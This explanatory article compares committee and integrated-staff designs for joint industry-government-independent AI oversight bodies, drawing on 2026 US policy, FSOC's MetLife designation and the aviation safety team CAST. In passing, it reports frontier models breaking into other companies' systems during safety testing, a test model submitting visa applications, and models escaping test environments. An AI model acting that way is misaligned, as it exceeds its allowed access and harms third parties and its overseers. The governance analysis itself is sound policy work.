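# Joint oversight bodies for AI: committees and integrated staffs that combine industry, government and independent members

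## What a joint oversight body is and why one is proposed for AI

A joint oversight body for artificial intelligence (a joint body) is an organisation in which people from industry, government and independent institutions share the work of overseeing AI developers or responding to incidents that AI systems cause. The most important developers here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Finance and oil-spill response have long had arrangements of this kind, but the idea is new for AI. The two basic forms are a committee, whose members represent the groups that sent them, and an integrated staff, whose members work under one head.

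Interest in joint oversight bodies grew in the summer of 2026 for practical reasons. Fears about the hacking abilities of new models pushed the US government to improvise regulation twice in one season, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. In early August, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that Meta had become the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models broke into another company's systems during safety testing. OpenAI's model had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In cases like these, most of the people who understand the model work for its developer rather than for the bodies with the legal power to issue orders.

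### What each member group brings

The members of a joint body fall into three member groups: industry, government and independent. Industry members bring knowledge and access that outsiders mostly lack unless the company lets them in. For example, a developer's engineers know how they trained a model, where its logs are and how to shut it down. But they also work for a firm that wants to release the model. If that interest prevails, the result is capture, meaning that the overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

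Government brings the legal power to compel a company to hand over documents, to forbid a release where a statute allows it, and to prosecute. It also has information about foreign hackers that it will not share with a company that lacks a security clearance. But government is not neutral in AI, because it buys models and has disputes with the companies that sell them. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared officials could "weaponize" model reviews against a company they were in conflict with. Londoño named Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

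Independent members add credibility. An independent member has no current job in, or material business tie to, the companies overseen or the government, so the public has some reason to believe her when she finds that a model is safe or that a company's account of an accident is complete. An outside auditor whom a developer hires and pays does not qualify, because she has a business tie to the developer. However, a person with no ties usually has no access either. One remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with ongoing, employee-level access inside a developer.

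### Committee and integrated staff

Committee members keep their posts elsewhere. They meet perhaps every month or quarter and decide by vote or consensus. The company or agency that sent a member, called her home organisation, can recall her. An integrated staff is a standing organisation in which people from several member groups work in mixed teams under one head. Many of them are secondees, people lent to the joint body by their home organisations for a fixed time. The home organisation usually still pays the secondee and very likely controls her next job.

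Suppose a developer submits a new model, and the test results show that it can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. If the joint body is a committee, a secretariat circulates the results, the members take them home, their organisations settle on positions, and the matter comes to a vote at the next meeting. In an integrated staff, a government cyber specialist, a secondee from a rival developer and an independent researcher can read the results together on the day they arrive and send the head a recommendation, on which she decides. (That a rival's engineer is reading the file is a problem in its own right.)

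A committee gives every group a visible say, and members who are outvoted can publicly explain why they voted no. An integrated staff works faster and probably understands the AI model better, but much depends on who appoints its head and what the head can do without approval. Organisations often combine the two, with a committee as the board and a staff working under it. The organisation chart of such a hybrid may not show who can stop a release, so this is worth checking separately.

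### Routine oversight and incident response

A joint body may have two different jobs, routine oversight and incident response. Routine oversight means writing standards, testing models, and approving or refusing their release. It takes weeks or months, and the developer can contest a finding. Delays cost money and may weaken the developer's competitive position. Incident response begins after a system has, for example, broken into a server or copied itself somewhere it should not be. Someone must then decide within hours, on partial information, whether to cut the system off, whom to warn and which logs to preserve.

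A committee that can act only by vote is poorly suited to an overnight emergency. It can prepare by granting delegated authority, which lets one officer act within stated limits without a vote. Emergency services also use unified command, in which several organisations with legal duties set objectives together and one operations chief carries them out. A joint body can use different structures for approving models and responding to emergencies, since a design that works well for approvals may be useless in an emergency.

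### What the United States had in place by December 2026

American policy moved quickly in 2026 but did not produce a joint body. President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May, but cancelled the event because he feared the text would make the country lose its lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence service, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes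 & Gray, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

A developer with a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days but does not have to, since the order creates no mandatory licence or clearance. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get a model early, according to the clause quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does, although press accounts mostly described the access simply as a review before public release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether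 their release timetables need to allow for the window.

On August 4, officials went through the detailed framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it, and it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The known details come from leaks. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national-security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either condition. A mixed group of administration officials would review the models, with no single agency in charge. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese releases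 that worry Washington most.

The secrecy drew criticism from people who rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for public safety cannot work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is on the other side of the debate over regulation, called the result a de facto licensing regime negotiated behind closed doors. Both complaints are relevant to the case for a joint body. A few large companies had a private hearing, smaller ones did not, and no account of the meeting mentions independent participants.

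On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which became known as the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Each company agreed to set up an independent committee within or alongside its board of directors, bring in external auditors, monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, and run an internal unit that checks whether the monitoring works. *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026), an account of the signed document by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, adds that the companies will consult regularly on common standards.

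Despite the word "joint" in that title, each of these committees belongs to a single company, and neither governments nor independent members have a right to seats on it. The outside auditors are under contract to the firms they audit. Only the regular consultations involve more than one company, and those are among competitors.

On 4 October, Trump announced the government's own body, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other named members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force is to reach out to AI companies, consumers, public interest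 groups and religious organisations, but these groups have no seats on it.

The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. The Financial Express reported that the Force must also examine how AI incidents reach the government and recommend improvements under existing legal authorities. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. By the time it adopted the charter, the Force had already taken its first "action". According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, it was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. One of those leaders, the Pentagon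 official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI-related investigations and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*). Its members, too, all come from inside government. On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day, according to White House wording carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with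 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make a broken promise easier to notice but do not make the accord enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still called it "nonbinding".

### The main positions

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading developers called for outside scrutiny of frontier models, and Axios compared their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block releases from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the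 proposal closest to a joint body. He suggested a standards body funded by industry and overseen by government, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organisation. It is private and industry-funded, and it writes and enforces rules for the industry under a government agency that can approve, amend or override what it does. Clayton supervised such organisations as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020.

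The broad agreement among these three rivals is some cause for concern, because they already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Critics fear regulatory capture through rules that entrench the biggest firms. Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting and signed the September accord, under which each company mainly oversees itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was reportedly writing his own memo.

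The main alternative in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the largest developers would also undergo continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations", and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, the bill would override many state laws on frontier safety. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, not inside the national security apparatus.

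The bill keeps the member groups apart, with companies reporting, private verifiers assessing and a cabinet secretary giving orders. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted such verification and so is not a disinterested judge, praised the competition among verifiers and the government's power to revoke their licences. It also rightly argued that the government needs ways to make a company fix weaknesses early, and not only once a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom did not address another weakness, which is that lenient verifiers will find customers if developers may choose who verifies them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might get a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027,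 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Data & Society, a research institute, raised a more basic objection after the administration announced that it intended to test models before release. Early reports described an oversight working group with only government and industry members. In *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight*, the institute warned that this risked formalising collaboration with the companies under evaluation while shutting out independent researchers, labour representatives, consumer advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI systems affect. Including these groups would be hard because they do not share a single interest, and somebody would have to choose among them.

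On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body with a narrower job. It would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public. The signatories wanted frontier models cut off from outside networks at first and put under independent oversight, because they consider voluntary commitments inadequate, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). But a few days earlier Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

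### What a design has to settle

Most of these proposals are clearer about what a body should do than about how it would work internally. Much depends on how it reaches decisions, whether one member group can block them, how many votes or senior posts go to government and to independent people, and who chooses and pays those people. The body's speed has to be weighed against its likely errors, since taking three months to approve a test may be too slow when models appear every few weeks, but a decision made in a day may be wrong. When a system escapes human control, someone has to give orders to a company's engineers, who need to know beforehand whose orders to follow. It also matters whether a court, a legislature or the people harmed can hold anyone to account if the body clears a model that then does serious harm, or whether each member group can blame the other two.

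## How a committee of representatives decides

The work done before a meeting settles much of what a committee formally decides there. Suppose a committee for AI has nine members, three each from industry, government and independent institutions, and has to decide how long developers must keep logs of what their models do. The secretariat, a small permanent office that serves the committee, writes a paper with three options (30 days, 90 days or a year) and recommends one. The members then take the paper back to their own organizations. A developer's lawyers work out the cost of storage, while an agency's investigators point out that they often hear of a break-in months after it happened. An independent member may have only a few colleagues to consult.

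At the meeting, the members argue, usually amend the recommendation, and then vote, or the chair asks whether anyone objects. Members who lose can put their reasons in the minutes. This doesn't change that day's decision, but a court or a later committee may take up their argument. Other people then carry out the decision. In this case, the developers' engineers change their storage settings, and a government inspector may check that they did. The committee has few staff of its own, so a decision the companies dislike can still fail after it passes.

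### Delegates and trustees

A delegate votes as her organisation has instructed her, while a trustee votes on her own judgement after hearing the evidence. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee's position in a 1774 speech, when he told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement and would not sacrifice it to their opinion. Most committee members have instructions on large points but can decide small ones themselves.

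Instructions change how delegates bargain. Suppose a developer has told its delegate to accept no more than 90 days, and an investigator then explains that the evidence of the last break-in surfaced on day 140. The delegate may be convinced, but she has to ask the developer for new instructions, so the matter waits until the next meeting. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being bound can be an advantage in bargaining, because the other side must give way or get nothing. If several delegates are bound, however, there may be no option they can all accept.

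A trustee can look for trades, such as keeping security logs for a year in return for keeping everything else for only 30 days, but her company may disown the deal or recall her. A delegate's agreement is harder to get but more reliable, because the company has already approved it.

How members get their seats affects which role they play. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI in which developers would jointly elect the industry board members, instead of each firm having its own seat. Thomas argues that this would make it harder for a single firm to push through rules that favour it. An elected member would also answer to several rival firms, so no one company could easily instruct her.

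### Decision rules

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A supermajority is any higher threshold, often two-thirds. Consensus means that no member still objects, and it is usually reached without a formal vote. Unanimity means that every member votes yes. With all nine committee members present, these rules apply as follows.

| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
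| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 6 | 4 |
| Consensus | Usually no vote | 1, who must object openly |
| Unanimity | 9 | 1, who need only abstain |

If each group has three members, no group can block a proposal alone under the first two rules. Under the two-thirds rule, the industry members need only one ally to block it. Seats are only a rough guide to a group's voting power, which depends on how often its votes change the result. Consensus and unanimity both give every member a veto, but consensus is easier to reach in practice because a lukewarm member can let a proposal through by staying quiet, while an objector has to speak up in front of people she will meet again.

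All of these rules favour whatever happens when the committee does nothing. If a developer needs the committee's approval to release a model, four members can block the release under the two-thirds rule. If the developer may release the model unless the committee objects, the same four can prevent an objection. Whether a high threshold reduces the risk of a harmful release may therefore depend on which default applies.

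### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for threats to the financial system as a whole. It can designate a financial company that is not a bank as systemically important, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter rules. The Council has ten voting members with one vote each, and the Treasury Secretary is the chair (U.S. Code, *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*). One seat belongs to an independent member with insurance expertise. Roy Woodall, a former Kentucky insurance commissioner, held it for most of the 2010s. Woodall (2015) told Congress in *Testimony of S. Roy Woodall, Jr* that all the other voting members except the Treasury Secretary were federal financial regulators.

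Under the U.S. Code, the Council also has five advisory members, including one state regulator each for insurance, banking and securities. No company has a seat. The Council is therefore good evidence of how agencies with different duties decide together, but weaker evidence of how industry members would behave.

Under the federal regulation in the eCFR, the Financial Stability Oversight Council can designate a company only with the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair's. When all ten voting seats are filled, a designation needs seven votes, so four members can block it. The Treasury Secretary, as chair, can block it alone. If one seat is vacant, six votes are enough. An abstention does not lower the threshold, so it has the same effect as a no vote. The Council must reach the threshold twice, first for the proposed designation and then for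 the final one, and may not delegate either vote. In an emergency, the Council can waive or modify its usual procedure.

MetLife, a large life insurer, was the fourth company to go through this process. In the preliminary vote in September 2014, all but one member voted yes, and the other voted "present", according to BenefitsPRO's *MetLife strongly disagrees with systemic tag* (2014). MetLife then had 30 days to request a hearing, as Insurance Journal's *MetLife ‘Strongly Disagrees’ with Systemically Risky Designation* (2014) explained, although it had already sent the regulators thousands of pages of objections. The hearing was on 3 November, and the final vote was in December. R Street Institute's *Big SIFI news* reported that the members voted nine to one, with only Woodall against, after an 18-month investigation.

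Woodall had also dissented when the Council designated Prudential, another insurer, in 2013. He complained that the Council had missed a chance to help insurance regulators at home and abroad by identifying risky activities, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC falling short on reviewing insurers, insurance members say* (2013). In the MetLife case he again wanted an activities-based approach, in which regulators look for dangerous practices and address them at every firm that engages in them. A second, nonvoting member also dissented. State insurance regulators accused the federal agencies of ignoring their contributions, according to *MetLife Sifi fight draws in state regulators*.

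Adam Hamm, the state insurance commissioner on the Council, said that he and Woodall struggled to explain state insurance regulation to colleagues who came mostly from banking (Insurance Journal, 2016). Nine votes from people with similar backgrounds are weaker evidence than nine independent judgements. Woodall may still have been wrong. Insurers lobbied to keep him when his term was running out (Insurance Journal, *Insurers Push to Keep Industry Expert Woodall on U.S. Regulatory Council*, 2017), and bank regulators may have seen dangers that an insurance specialist would overlook.

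MetLife sued in January 2015. Its opening brief used the dissents and attacked the Council for refusing to consider what designation would cost. According to MetLife, its chief executive had told the Council in confidence that MetLife had hired a firm to look at ways to break up the company. The Council answered that the law did not expressly require it to weigh costs against benefits.

In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer, of the federal district court in Washington, rescinded the designation. She held that the Council had departed from its own 2012 guidance without explaining why. She read the guidance as requiring the Council to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the Council had assumed the distress and examined its consequences. She also held that the Council's refusal to consider the cost to MetLife was arbitrary. The government appealed, then dropped the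 appeal in 2018.

The Council had two more votes than the two-thirds rule required, but its decision ran into trouble because of the reasoning behind it and because the company never accepted it. All four designated companies had lost the label by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The label did have some effect in the meantime. GE Capital, for example, sold off much of its business and then persuaded the Council to remove the label.

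The Council has since repeatedly revised its approach to using the power. Its 2019 guidance put activities first and required it to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress. In 2023 the Council removed all three commitments, and in 2026 it proposed changing the guidance again, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Proposed FSOC Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026). Hulse (2024), a critic of the 2023 version, told Congress that it was curiously similar to the procedures in place before the MetLife ruling. By December 2025 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who has one of the ten votes, was calling the idea of designating non-banks "misguided from the start", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). Most of the voting members are presidential appointees,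 so a new administration can in time change the majority as well as the chair.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) has no power to give orders. The US government and the aviation industry formed it in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines had killed 841 people in 30 months. A White House commission had just set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. CAST's members include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA, the Defense Department, Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Government and industry each provide one co-chair. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work for more than a decade, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

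CAST decides by consensus. Each organisation sends senior officials who have the authority to commit it to specific actions. They may consult their organisations first, but once they have agreed, the other members expect them to act. They can speak freely because the others treat what they say as confidential and may not pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

CAST begins choosing safety measures by studying accident reports. Its first analysis team examined ten well-documented accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground, laid out the chain of events in each, and noted what people had done wrong or failed to do. For each problem, the team devised possible remedies and scored their likely effectiveness, producing a list of 106. A separate implementation team then examined whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations,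 achievable on time, possible without lengthy rulemaking and acceptable to the public. This process produced eight safety projects. A later team on approach and landing accidents started with 192 possible remedies, which CAST consolidated into five projects.

A third, permanent team ranks the projects against each other. It weights every past accident by severity and estimates how much of its risk each project would have removed. Roughly speaking, a project with a 40 per cent chance of preventing a crash that killed everyone on board would score 0.4 for that crash, and its total score is the sum over all the accidents on file. CAST then compares the reduction in risk with the cost. By October 2007 it had adopted 65 projects and completed 40 of them.

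The members' own organisations, including the FAA, carry out the plan. Airlines retrain crews and change procedures, and manufacturers alter designs. The system is voluntary, but according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and can put an airline that has not under closer surveillance.

CAST also gets data from a sharing programme whose members account for 99 per cent of US airline operations. From these data it learned, for example, that cockpit warnings of approaching terrain sometimes went off when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were learning to ignore them. CAST adopted two measures in response, and reports of false alerts fell. A single airline might well have attributed the same alerts to something peculiar to its own fleet or routes.

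This process is slow. The team on loss of control in flight started in September 1999, and CAST accepted its analysis in December 2000, before implementation planning had begun. Work on turbulence also started in late 1999, but the projects did not start until 2003. By this measure CAST was no faster than the Financial Stability Oversight Council, though it was better at making decisions that lasted.

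### How much of the fall in risk is due to CAST

Matthews reported that the risk of fatal accidents in the United States had fallen by 73 per cent by 2007. This figure is an estimate by CAST's permanent ranking team of how much risk the projects removed, so it depends on the same scores the team used to choose them. Matthews had also taken part in the programme he was describing.

The more common claim is a fall of 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes the fall to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". An FAA paper published by the road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), uses the same wording and says that the good safety record is due "in part" to the voluntary measures. People who credit the whole fall to CAST are claiming more than the FAA does.

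CAST's own data allow a rough check on whether the fall happened. CAST measures fatality risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills half of those on board counts as 0.5. A CAST presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives 43.9 planeloads for 1987 to 2000, or about 3.1 a year. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) gives 13.9 for 2000 to 2022, or about 0.6 a year. The annual figure fell by roughly 81 per cent, and both periods are long enough to smooth out a few bad years. The fall per flight was probably somewhat larger, because traffic grew.

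So the fall is real, but the number of accidents dropped much less. It went from 77 in the first period to 65 in the second, or from 5.5 to 2.8 a year, a reduction of about half. These counts include wrecked aircraft in which nobody died. The choice of measure matters because, according to CAST, its original goal concerned the fatal accident rate, while its later goal, a further cut of at least 50 per cent between 2010 and 2025, concerned fatality risk. The data end in 2022, so they exclude the mid-air collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

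The evidence does not support a precise estimate of how much of the improvement CAST caused, because the measures reached nearly all US airlines at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Terrain warning systems helped nearly eliminate one of the deadliest kinds of accident, but the FAA required them, so some of the credit belongs to ordinary regulation. CAST probably sped up changes that would otherwise have come later and less evenly.

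### When committees work and when they stall

CAST's members could all examine the same accident reports, which public investigators had usually written. They also shared an interest in preventing accidents, since every airline suffers when the public becomes afraid of flying, and pilots have the most direct interest. The same organisations worked together for years, so a member that broke a promise would have had to face the others at the next meeting.

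The members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council also had repeated contact, but they disagreed about what the evidence meant. MetLife had not collapsed, so the argument was about a hypothetical collapse. Interests also differed, because a designation burdens one company and benefits everyone else. MetLife therefore had good reason to fight its designation, and it could not bargain from within the council because it had no seat.

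The main benefit of a committee is that it gains the consent of those who must comply. An airline that has helped to choose a training programme is less likely to go to court over it. Relying on consent also has a drawback. CAST's tests favour measures that members can afford and that need no lengthy rulemaking, so an expensive measure that only regulation could impose is at a disadvantage. If the industry does not want to pay to remove the main danger, a consensus committee may work smoothly without addressing it.

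For AI, this suggests that a committee could do well at learning from incidents. Developers share an interest in this, since the government's improvised restrictions in 2026 hit first Anthropic and then OpenAI. A committee could collect reports of models that escaped from test environments, compare the causes and agree on better containment. Blocking one company's release of a model would be much closer to the MetLife case, because that company would bear the loss, its rivals on the committee would profit, and the argument would be about harm that has not happened yet.

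The comparison with CAST is also weaker on data. CAST's analysts had 14 years of accident records covering about 118 million departures, in aircraft that changed slowly. AI developers have a much shorter record, and each new model may fail in ways that the last one did not. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) found a similar problem in aviation, where current data and methods cannot predict the safety effects of "transformative changes". AI developers also compete directly, and a full account of an incident may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Confidentiality rules like CAST's would help, but they would also keep the public from seeing the evidence.

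Even willing members may stop once they have done the minimum. Thomas expects an AI self-regulatory organisation without outside pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then do no more. He would let the supervisor, the government agency above it, request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate. CAST faced milder pressure from its ten-year public target. Thomas also dismisses councils of several agencies, including the Financial Stability Oversight Council, as "cumbersome". The 18-month delay in MetLife's case supports his view, although part of any such delay comes from hearing the company's side, which a faster body would also have to do.

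### Who writes the papers

Committee members have other jobs and can't investigate every question themselves, so they depend on whoever writes their papers. That person chooses which options and evidence to include, and in what order. In the log example, if the secretariat leaves out the one-year option, the committee probably won't choose it, even though any member is free to propose it.

In December 2025, Treasury staff briefed the members of the Financial Stability Oversight Council on possible changes to its designation guidance. The Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council and has a veto, was therefore also in charge of the staff who prepared the briefing. A poor written explanation can also undermine a decision after the vote. In 2015, a critic told the Senate Banking Committee that the Council's published explanations for designating Prudential and MetLife mostly asserted conclusions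 without data. Whether or not that criticism was fair, the judge in the MetLife case based her ruling on the Council's written reasoning.

CAST spreads the work over joint teams from government and industry, which makes it harder for one organisation to slant the analysis. The teams also follow a written method, so a member can check how a remedy got its score. An AI committee would find this kind of checking difficult at first, because the developer whose model caused an incident may hold the only complete logs. If the developer also writes the first account of the incident, the other members can question it but have little to compare it with.

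Under Thomas's proposal, full-time technical staff would draft the rules, with employees seconded from the developers on the drafting committees. The board could only approve a draft or send it back, and it would rarely see the options that the staff had discarded.

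## How an integrated staff works

If the people who write a committee's papers shape many of its decisions, one response is to let them make the decisions too. In an integrated staff, the people who examine the evidence also draft the order, and the head of the staff signs it. The head works full-time, assigns people to teams and can take anyone off a case.

A governing board appoints the head of an integrated staff, approves her budget and sets the limits of her authority. The board can dismiss her and may hear appeals from developers, but it stays out of individual cases. If the board is a committee, questions about votes and vetoes also come up there, but less often.

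### Mixed teams

Below the head, people work in teams that each have a task. An AI body would probably need at least five.

| Team | Task |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches incident reports, test results and developers' logs for signs of trouble |
| Technical analysis | Reproduces the problem and estimates how serious it is |
| Operations | Works out practical measures with developers' engineers and checks that they carry them out |
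| Legal | Advises on what the head has the power to order |
| Communications | Informs developers, agencies and the public |

Each team mixes people from several member groups, and its leader and deputy come from different ones. If a secondee from a developer leads technical analysis, for example, her deputy might be a government cyber specialist. The deputy sees the same evidence and can take a disagreement straight to the head. He can't veto the team's recommendation, because that would turn every team into a small committee. (SHAEF, the Allied headquarters in Europe in the Second World War, mixed American and British officers in a similar way.)

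Grouping staff by task also makes it harder for them to form blocs. If industry people sat in one unit and officials in another, each unit would tend to settle on a position before hearing the other's evidence. In a mixed team, they argue about the same log on the same day. This requires them to share one case file, which causes problems with secrecy.

An integrated staff also hides disagreement from outsiders, because it issues one decision under one name. A rule letting any team member attach a written dissent to a recommendation would record some of that disagreement, as a committee's minutes do.

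### From first signal to order

Suppose an integrated staff has to decide how long developers keep their logs. Its monitoring team notices that in two recent break-ins the developer couldn't reconstruct what its model had done, because it had deleted the logs after 30 days. The technical analysts review older cases and find that keeping logs for 90 days would usually have been enough, but not for one break-in whose evidence surfaced on day 140.

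An engineer on the team, seconded from a developer, points out that records of the commands a model ran take up far less space than full transcripts. She suggests keeping the commands for a year and the transcripts for 90 days. The deputy, an independent researcher, thinks 90 days is too short and writes a one-paragraph dissent explaining why. Meanwhile, the operations team asks several developers how soon they could change their settings, and the lawyers check the plan against privacy law. The head reads the recommendation and the dissent, talks to the engineer and the deputy, and signs an order with a deadline. Afterwards, the operations team inspects a sample of logs.

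All this could take a week or two. But the developers' managers have not agreed to anything, so a company may well contest the order. The head also has only the powers the board has given her. If the board keeps general rules for itself, she can only recommend this one, and the board has to consider it at its next meeting.

### Pay, promotion and the next job

The engineer in this example knew about storage because she works for a developer, which is also a reason for her colleagues to be wary of her advice. The terms of her posting affect how far they can trust it.

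The UK Civil Service normally leaves a secondee on her home organisation's contract and payroll. The host reimburses the cost, but her pension and career still depend on her employer. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has used a secondment agreement that has the employer handle any misconduct under its own procedures. An AI body should not copy that clause, because a secondee who passed a rival's test results to her employer would face discipline from the company that had gained from the leak.

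Promotion is harder to deal with. The head can write the secondee's appraisal, and the employer can promise to count it, but if the company passes her over two years later, nobody outside it will know why. A developer could also recall a secondee whose findings it disliked. To prevent a company from quietly withdrawing someone in the middle of a case, the agreement can limit recall to a few stated reasons, such as illness or redundancy, and require notice to the board.

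Postings vary in length. The Civil Service's *GovXchange programme* has a suggested length of about 12 weeks for a single piece of work, while UKGI, which manages the British state's shareholdings, takes in finance specialists for nine to 18 months through its *Secondment programme*. Someone who stays for 12 weeks barely learns the job and has little reason to shift her loyalty. She may become a real colleague over 18 months, but by then her knowledge of how developers train models will be several generations of models out of date.

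Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest steps out of a case. A secondee should not judge her own employer's model, and probably not a rival's either, since her employer gains if the rival's release is late. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a rule against both would keep industry secondees out of almost every decision about a particular model. They could still build tests, look for common causes across incidents and help write general rules. This is a smaller role than many people imagine when they talk about bringing in industry expertise.

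Limits on working for a developer after leaving the staff have to differ for secondees and permanent staff. A secondee is supposed to go back to her company, so the most an oversight body can do is bar her for a time from handling the body's business there. It can bar permanent staff for, say, a year from joining a developer they have examined. A much longer ban would put off good applicants, because the developers are the main employers in the field.

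In its 2023 draft *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, set out four ways to staff such a body. A permanent staff has fewer conflicts of interest but costs more and has little turnover to bring in new talent. A small permanent core with rotating fellows from companies and universities is cheaper and more up to date, but it raises conflicts of interest, and companies might withhold their AI tools for fear of losing trade secrets. Part-time contractors have similar conflicts, and there may not be enough of them. The fourth option is to have a government-funded research centre do the analysis, which reduces conflicts but may not save money.

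### Industry 100

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has company employees working part-time in its teams under a scheme called Industry 100. They work there between one day a week and one day a month, and all need a government security clearance. Their employers keep paying their salaries and the NCSC pays them nothing, an arrangement meant "to maintain independence".

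In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told Canada's parliamentary defence committee that people from competing companies in the scheme work alongside officials on neutral ground, without a commercial transaction. The rule on pay may be meant to avoid such a transaction, since a company that receives no fee is not selling the government anything. The same rule would make secondees less independent in a body that oversees their own employers.

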